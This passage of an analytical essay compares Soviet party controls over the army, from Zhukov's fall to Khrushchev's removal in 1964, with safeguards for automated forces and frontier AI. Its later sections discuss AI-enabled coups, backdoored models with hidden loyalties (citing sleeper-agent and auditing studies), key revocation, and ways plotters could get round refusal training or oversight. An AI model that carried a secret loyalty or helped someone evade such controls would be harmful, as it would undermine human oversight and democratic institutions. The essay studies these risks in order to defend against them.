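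The party kept much of Zhukov's programme. By the autumn of 1958 its official doctrine was that political work should improve discipline, strengthen one-man command and help units complete their combat training. Zhukov had set the same aims for political officers in 1956. In an article of August 1958 that resembled Zhukov's speech to those officers, Golikov told political departments to give up their bureaucratic habits, work in the field and on ships at sea, and pay attention to tactics and gunnery. The party rejected Zhukov's methods more than his aims, above all the methods that had made its leaders more dependent on the minister for information about the army.

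Control at the top became more personal. Khrushchev, who added the premiership to his post as First Secretary in March 1958, set himself up as supreme commander-in-chief. A later CIA essay on the Soviet succession described the Supreme Military Council, which he chaired, as his personal instrument of control over the army. This was hard to reconcile with the case for collective rule that he had made against Zhukov.

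### October 1964

Khrushchev was on holiday with Mikoyan at Pitsunda, on the Black Sea, when the Presidium met in Moscow on 12 October 1964 to remove him. Leonid Mlechin's *The October (1964) Plenum and the Fate of the Country* (2014) describes how the members withdrew his latest memorandum on agriculture and called the Central Committee to Moscow without telling him. That evening Brezhnev telephoned and asked him to return, supposedly to discuss farming. Khrushchev's colleagues were using two methods he had used himself in 1957, when he assembled the Central Committee to save his position and then dismissed Zhukov while Zhukov was abroad.

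Vladimir Semichastny, the head of the KGB, met Khrushchev at the airport on 13 October. He replaced Khrushchev's bodyguards and cut off his outside telephone calls. Khrushchev resisted the Presidium's attacks that afternoon but gave in the next morning. A plenum met at six in the evening on 14 October and listened to Suslov for two hours. Nobody asked to speak, and the members voted unanimously to remove Khrushchev from his posts. He stayed on the Central Committee until the next congress because expelling him required a secret ballot, which the organisers did not want to risk.

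As far as anyone has shown, the army was not involved in the plot against Khrushchev. In December 1964 the CIA found almost no evidence that officers had taken an active part. One Soviet source had heard that the plotters approached Malinovsky in advance and that he promised the army would not rally to Khrushchev. Marshal Grechko may also have known. The analysts thought it most likely that the army's leaders had been told to do nothing and had obeyed.

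Other evidence suggests that Malinovsky was more active. *Khrushchev in retirement* (2020), on Marjorie Farquharson's blog, includes a 1979 account by the historian Roy Medvedev in which Khrushchev left for Moscow after harsh exchanges with both Brezhnev and Malinovsky. Malinovsky also reportedly suggested to Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, that the army had played a key role. However, Mlechin mentions only Brezhnev's calls to Pitsunda, and Malinovsky had reason to exaggerate his part once the plot had succeeded. All these reports put him on the plotters' side by 13 October, but none describes him moving any units.

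The Directorate's part is even harder to find. Yepishev rose from candidate to full member of the Central Committee in November 1964, but so did seven others, and the CIA thought the promotion looked routine. There is no sign that political officers warned Khrushchev or worked for his opponents. Their reports went up to the Secretariat and the Presidium, and Brezhnev was in charge in Moscow while Khrushchev was away, so a warning sent through the proper channels would have reached the plotters.

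The KGB did more to keep the army quiet. According to Mlechin, Semichastny ordered military counter-intelligence, especially its officers in the Moscow Military District, to tell him at once about even minor troop movements. Mlechin writes popular history without references, and Semichastny told parts of his own story many years later. But the order is plausible, because the plotters needed some way to check what the troops were doing before they could trust Malinovsky's assurance or feel safe. The CIA had separately concluded that the plot could not have succeeded without the KGB's complicity.

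### Did the system protect the party or its leader?

Many officers had little wish to help Khrushchev. He had cut military budgets, reduced the ground forces, made the rocket forces a separate service and gambled on placing missiles in Cuba. Time explained in 1960 that he wanted a smaller army because the country was short of workers but kept nearly four million men in uniform and spent a quarter of its national income on defence. That January he had announced a cut of 1.2 million men, about 250,000 of them officers. Mlechin adds that an earlier cut of the same size, in May 1956, had left many young officers without decent work. Zhukov was defence minister then, so Khrushchev was not solely to blame.

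Malinovsky, Grechko and Chuikov owed their positions to Khrushchev. Malinovsky, whom he chose as defence minister in 1957, depended on him, but this did not help Khrushchev when he was removed in 1964. Personal loyalty might have mattered if he had asked for help, but he is not known to have ordered any commander to protect him, so the marshals never had to refuse him openly.

The party's controls over the army did not protect Khrushchev in 1964, which is consistent with their purpose. Political officers answered to the party's central bodies, and by 13 October those bodies had turned against him. The party leaders could now change their First Secretary without any general deciding the result, whereas in June 1957 they had needed Zhukov to settle a dispute.

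But October 1964 was an easier test than June 1957. The Presidium was almost united against Khrushchev, he gave up overnight, and a plenum confirmed the decision the same day. No officer received conflicting orders from two groups that each claimed to speak for the party. If Khrushchev had flown to Kiev instead and told the district's commander to defend him, the commander, his political general and the local KGB officers would all have had to decide whom to serve, because the rules of 1958 did not cover that choice.

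The plot against Khrushchev was not certain to succeed. Torigian (2022), in *You Don't Know Khrushchev Well*, uses recently released archives to argue that Khrushchev could have taken countermeasures, that timing mattered and that the plotters thought they were taking a great risk. Mlechin repeats a story that Brezhnev broke down in tears and said Khrushchev would kill them all. If Torigian is right, the party's controls alone cannot explain the army's inaction, because an earlier warning or a more determined Khrushchev might have forced officers to choose sides.

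The controls made it difficult for officers to act together against the party leadership, but did not settle who counted as the leadership when its members disagreed. In practice this favoured whoever controlled the Secretariat, the KGB and a majority of the Presidium. Khrushchev had relied on the Secretariat and the KGB in October 1957, but by October 1964 he had lost control of both, along with his majority in the Presidium.

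Because the army had stayed passive during Khrushchev's removal, the new leaders owed it less than Khrushchev had owed Zhukov. They rewarded the security service more visibly. Its head, Semichastny, became a full member of the Central Committee, and his predecessor and ally, Aleksandr Shelepin, entered the Presidium. The military budget for 1965 fell by 500 million roubles. Despite rumours in Moscow that Malinovsky would lose his job, he remained defence minister until he died in 1967. The CIA's *Soviet Military-Political Relations Six Months After Khrushchev* (1965) reported few outward signs of policy disputes by June of that year.

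### Zhukov's return and the end of the Directorate

Khrushchev's fall improved Zhukov's position. Since Zhukov's retirement in 1958, official writers had played down his part in the war and the KGB had monitored his conversations. In 1963, after the KGB reported his complaints about the leadership, the Presidium had Brezhnev and two colleagues warn him to stop. Two years later Brezhnev was First Secretary and needed the war's heroes for the twentieth anniversary of victory. On 8 May 1965 he mentioned Zhukov in a speech in the Kremlin, and the audience applauded at length. The next day Zhukov stood with the other marshals on Lenin's Mausoleum for the parade.

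Khrushchev's successors restored Zhukov's reputation as a soldier but gave him no command and no seat on the Central Committee. He was 68 and had been out of office for more than seven years, so he was much less of a risk than he had seemed to Khrushchev. His memoirs appeared in 1969, after the censors cut them and had him add a flattering mention of Brezhnev's war service. He died in June 1974, and the state placed his ashes in the Kremlin wall.

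The Main Political Directorate lasted until 1991, seventeen years after Zhukov's death. In March 1990 the Communist Party gave up its constitutional monopoly of power, and in January 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev, president and General Secretary of the party, turned the Directorate into a state body. That August the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, joined a coup attempt while Gorbachev was on holiday in Crimea. Yazov sent the Taman and Kantemirov divisions into Moscow, as Bulganin had done against Beria in 1953. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because some commanders would not use force against the crowds. On 24 August Gorbachev ended political party activity in the armed forces, and within days the government abolished the Directorate.

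## What the case implies for automated forces with few controllers

The outcome of the Soviet crises of 1953 and 1957, like that of the August 1991 coup, depended on officers who could have acted otherwise. Automated forces, which are military or police systems that carry out orders with few or no human soldiers, would remove many such people from the chain of command. Some researchers fear that a small group could then seize a state without having to persuade an army.

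### Power without willing soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that seizing power has required soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the government working, and that these people can refuse, warn others or change sides. If AI systems could do their work, a head of government, a general or the head of an AI company might need only a few accomplices.

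Davidson and colleagues think the danger grows as institutions come to rely on AI systems that obey whoever is at the top. It grows further if someone makes a system secretly loyal to one person while it appears to serve the army. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons before its rivals caught up.

One of the few people who knew about Zhukov's sabotage school told the party, and once the school opened, any of its students might have talked as well. A secret force of two thousand drones would still need people to build and store it, but few of them would have to know what it was for.

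A plotter would not have to automate a whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stood aside. Beria's arrest needed only a few dozen officers inside the Kremlin.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, which would leave laws and institutions little time to adapt. The Bolsheviks took 24 years to permanently replace commissars with one-man command, and they still had not settled who ran the political directorate when Zhukov became defense minister.

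*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could arise without a plot. States have looked after their people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, rulers lose a reason to listen to the public, even if every step is legal and nobody intends the result. Dismissing a minister would not help, because no single official would be causing the problem.

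The arguments in all three works are about systems that nobody has built yet. The history of coups supports their premise that plotters need cooperation, but the Soviet case shows how readily people cooperate. No officer defended Zhukov at the plenum, and in 1956 the army put down the Hungarian uprising as ordered. Soldiers often obey orders they could refuse, so automation would remove a safeguard that was never reliable.

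### How far people still decide in late 2026

At the end of 2026, no state appears to have a force that could hold a city without human troops. People arm, launch and repair unmanned weapons, and commanders generally choose or approve the targets. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, called for designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It neither banned autonomous weapons nor defined the appropriate level. In Ukraine, pilots have used drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target the pilot has picked, so jamming the radio link no longer stops them.

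Human approval is also a weaker check when software has prepared the decision. An officer who has a few minutes to review a long list of suggested targets has the authority to reject them but little basis for doing so.

*Dario's Treebeard Problem*, a commentary by saanyaojha, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed limits on domestic autonomous weapons in a June 2026 essay. According to the commentary, Amodei worries about AI that works very efficiently for institutions with coercive power, as well as AI that misbehaves on its own. Domestic forces are the closest parallel to 1957, because plotters need control of the capital more than an army at the border.

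### Removing someone who holds the keys

Zhukov lost the power to command in October 1957 because officers recognised Malinovsky as minister. With automated forces, a dismissal works only if somebody also revokes the dismissed person's access, including passwords, cryptographic keys and any control hidden in the software. Until then, the machines would keep following that person's orders, even though everybody knew about the dismissal.

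A defence minister might command a brigade of unmanned vehicles near the capital that accept only orders with a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the cabinet dismissed the minister, an administrator would have to remove the minister's key from the list of valid keys, add the successor's and send the new list to every vehicle. If the administrator were loyal to the minister, the minister might keep control of the vehicles despite the cabinet's vote. Even if the administrator cooperated, vehicles out of radio contact would still have the old list.

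Engineers could build vehicles that stop taking orders unless they receive a fresh authorisation every six hours. A dismissed minister could then use isolated vehicles for six hours at most, but an enemy who jammed the radio for that long would disable the brigade. A one-hour limit would give the minister less time, but an hour of jamming would then be enough to disable the brigade. Even a few hours may be enough for a coup, as they were for Beria's arrest.

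Zhukov's remark that tanks could move only on his order was true in 1957 only as long as the tank commanders agreed, but it would be literally true of an automated brigade that accepted only his key.

Designers of an automated force must also decide in advance who may revoke a key and how the force should behave when two bodies both claim to be in charge. An automated army programmed to obey a majority of the Presidium would have given the plotters of June 1957 the force they lacked, while one programmed to obey the First Secretary would have let Khrushchev ignore both the Presidium and the Central Committee. Human commanders could wait, which gave the Central Committee's members time to reach Moscow. An automated force could also stay idle until the two bodies settled the matter, but a foreign enemy might take advantage of the pause.

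A commander whose access can't be revoked is also riskier to remove. Under the simple purge rule, this gives a ruler reason to keep a commander he distrusts, or to remove him before he gains that access.

### Reports, appeals and refusals

If the army replaced the crews of the imaginary tank regiment with software, the colonel could hold night exercises without exhausting anybody. He would also have no political officer reporting on him, no party meeting where his subordinates could complain, and no captains who might refuse to advance on the capital.

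An automatic record of the colonel's orders, sent to a body outside the army, could do part of the political officer's work. It would be more complete than the officer's memory, and the colonel could not put pressure on it as he could on an officer whose training he supervised. But the political officer also knew the crews and could tell a demanding exercise from a reckless one. The outside body would have to find the few orders that mattered among an enormous number of routine ones. It would probably use other AI systems to do this, and would then have to decide whether to trust them.

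Any party member in the regiment could write to the Central Committee. Designers could give AI systems a similar channel for reporting apparently illegal orders to an inspector or a court. A commander, or anyone else who could edit the systems' instructions, could defeat this, for example by narrowing the definition of an illegal order, much as one of Zhukov's regimental commanders stretched "service duties" to cover an unlit barracks. If the systems reported too readily, they would overwhelm the inspectors with false alarms, and an enemy might provoke more.

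Davidson and colleagues also want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Such a system might be more dependable than the officers of 1957, since it would have no career to protect. But a plotter could install an older version without this training, or split the plan into orders that each look harmless, such as sending one vehicle to block a bridge and another to guard a television station. Officers can deceive human soldiers in the same way, but soldiers talk to one another and may work out what they are part of.

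The few people left in an automated force would have more influence. The administrators who managed the keys and the technicians who installed the software would be in roughly the same position as the marshals in October 1957, because a change of command would depend on them. A plotter would have fewer people to win over, but anyone trying to stop the plot would also know whom to contact.

### Two signatures and sealed records

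Under split authorisation, a force acts only when several people approve. The Red Army used a form of this when commissars countersigned commanders' orders. Stalin twice dropped it when the army was struggling or had just fought badly, apparently because he thought a second signature made fighting harder.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Five people hold keys, any three can authorise an operation, and each has a 10 per cent chance of joining a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three join is about 0.9 per cent. If the force needs all five, the chance falls to 1 in 100,000. But if each keyholder is also unreachable 10 per cent of the time, a force that needs all five cannot act 41 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent for a force that needs three.

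The calculation fails if the keyholders depend on the same person. When one leader appoints all five and dismisses anyone who hesitates, five signatures offer little more protection than one. The marshals at the October plenum had separate commands and votes, but they all voted the same way. Split authorisation may also fail to constrain the person at the top of the chain. Two officers are needed to launch an American nuclear missile, but the president alone can order the launch.

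A tamper-resistant log deals with a different problem, the altering of records. A computer calculates a short fingerprint of each entry together with the fingerprint of the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so outsiders who hold a copy of the latest one can detect the change. With such a log, the editors of the June 1957 transcript could not have altered the transcript secretly. But nobody could have used the log to check whether Brezhnev was telling the truth about his talk with Furtseva. Orders that a commander sends by some other route would not appear in the log either. And somebody has to read the log in time, since a coup may take only a few hours.

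### Audits and the problem of copies

Split authorisation and logs are of little use if the software has a hidden loyalty. Even when the visible keys are in order, a secret phrase known to one person may make the system ignore them. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that independent experts audit AI systems for secret loyalties. They also warn that AI systems that help build their successors could pass a loyalty on to them.

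Software should be easier to vet than people. An auditor can copy a program, run it through thousands of simulated crises and examine its internal workings, which nobody could do with General Shtemenko. The auditor can even simulate a coup to see whether the program joins in, a test that a marshal would have recognised as a trap.

Experiments on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, give this argument qualified support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training the models on prompts that provoked it sometimes taught them to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

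Samuel Marks and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The test involved a single model with a planted aim, and an auditor facing a skilled plotter would have a harder job. Still, the result suggests that auditors need access to more than a finished system.

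Running the same software in every unit makes a missed flaw much more serious. Suppose a coup needs five of the ten units around a capital, and each unit's commander has a 5 per cent chance of joining. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that at least five join is about 1 in 16,000. Suppose instead that all ten units run the same software, with a 5 per cent chance that it contains a hidden loyalty to the plotter. The plotter then has a 1 in 20 chance of getting all ten units, and otherwise gets none.

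Comparing officers with copies of a program makes the officers seem more independent than they are, because officers influence one another. In October 1957, Khrushchev won over the high command as a group within days. The comparison also leaves out that an auditor who finds a flaw in one copy can repair all of them, whereas the party could never have ended disloyalty by examining a single officer. An army could reduce the risk of a common flaw by buying software from several suppliers, though this would cost more and make coordination harder. It would help less if the suppliers had all built on the same underlying model.

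An audit also covers only the version the auditors examined. If a commander can later install an update without their approval, the audit provides little information about the force that will receive his orders.

### Escaping oversight and capturing it

Zhukov's accusers feared a commander who could escape oversight, but Khrushchev's rise shows that an overseer can also use oversight to gain sole control. Within months of invoking collective rule against Zhukov, Khrushchev held the highest offices himself. The political officers were no obstacle because their reports went up to the Secretariat, which he headed.

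Safeguards against a rebellious general can make it easier for a president to take sole control of automated forces. If the president's office receives every log, appoints the auditors and can revoke any key, a general is unlikely to escape its control, but nobody else can check the president. Designers might give overseers only the power to halt units and let somebody else issue the orders. Even that power could decide a coup if an overseer halted the units that would have defended the legislature and left the others running.

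Political officers served the party rather than the law, so when the party's leaders turned on Khrushchev in 1964, the officers had no separate standard for judging whether the army should stand aside. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to follow the law instead of the wishes of whoever is in charge. An automated unit could then refuse an illegal order from either a general or the president.

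Loyalty to the law would not settle every case. A leader who controls the legislature can change the law, and one who controls the courts can have it reinterpreted. An official court condemned Tukhachevsky. Designers would also have to choose whose reading of the law a system should accept during a dispute that lasts hours. Even so, a plotter would have to change or corrupt a public rule, which is slower and easier to notice than changing the list of people a force obeys.

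Both dangers may appear in AI companies before they appear in armies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company can use its most advanced systems internally before anyone outside knows what they can do, which could let it accumulate power undetected and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. The paper's remedies include limits on which staff may use the strongest systems, and two supervisory bodies, a board and a technical team. Unless these bodies had independent standing, the head of the company could treat them as Zhukov treated the Main Political Directorate. The paper also recommends sharing information about internal systems with government agencies, which would give people outside the company their own source of information.

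### To whom would embedded inspectors report?

A proposal from late 2026 would put evaluators inside the companies that build the most advanced AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes this one of five principles for American legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and risk controls. Government agencies or testers they license would also examine each advanced model, and the government could block its release or internal use. The proposal covers companies, not armed forces, but automated forces may run on models those companies build.

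An embedded evaluator, like the regiment's political officer, would work inside an organisation while answering to somebody outside it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. The stated aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. The Presidium likewise understood less about Zhukov's ministry than the ministry itself did.

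METR publishes its findings, so the public is one of the parties it reports to, but the company it inspects can influence how much the public learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. It removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the cuts and state whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they cannot check the conclusions against it.

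How to pay evaluators is a further difficulty. Anthropic holds that they should neither own shares in the company they inspect nor depend on it financially. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody had settled how to fund them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose, and proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding.

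Anthropic had already suggested that some findings go to the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft under which evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department and report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

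The draft bill would probably not cover a model with a secret loyalty. According to Bot Mutiny, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. A model that secretly serves the head of the company that built it does not evade those controls in that sense. Amodei's broader November proposal covers "other key national security risks" and would let the government block anything that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.

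Reporting to the Commerce Department also raises the question of whom the department's own testers answer to. Its testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is small, with a budget of $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an earlier account that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

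Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which would help a neglected office. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or suppress its findings. The comparison with 1957 gives this fear more weight for military AI, because the president also commands the armed forces. Inspectors who reported only to the White House could warn the president about a disloyal general or company, but they would have no one else to report to if the president were the threat.

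Amodei's proposal offers some protection against an overbearing government by requiring decisions to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Zhukov had no such protection, since the Presidium decided his case while he was abroad. But a fair procedure does not determine who receives the inspectors' reports.

Sending the same findings to several bodies that do not answer to one another, such as a regulator, a legislative committee with members from rival parties, and a court, could reduce the danger. Inspectors would also need the right to say publicly when somebody had withheld evidence, as METR could in November. A government would find this hardest to accept for weapons, whose weaknesses it has good reason to hide. It could give a few legislators and judges security clearance to read the full reports, but somebody other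 than the commander-in-chief would then have to decide who was cleared.
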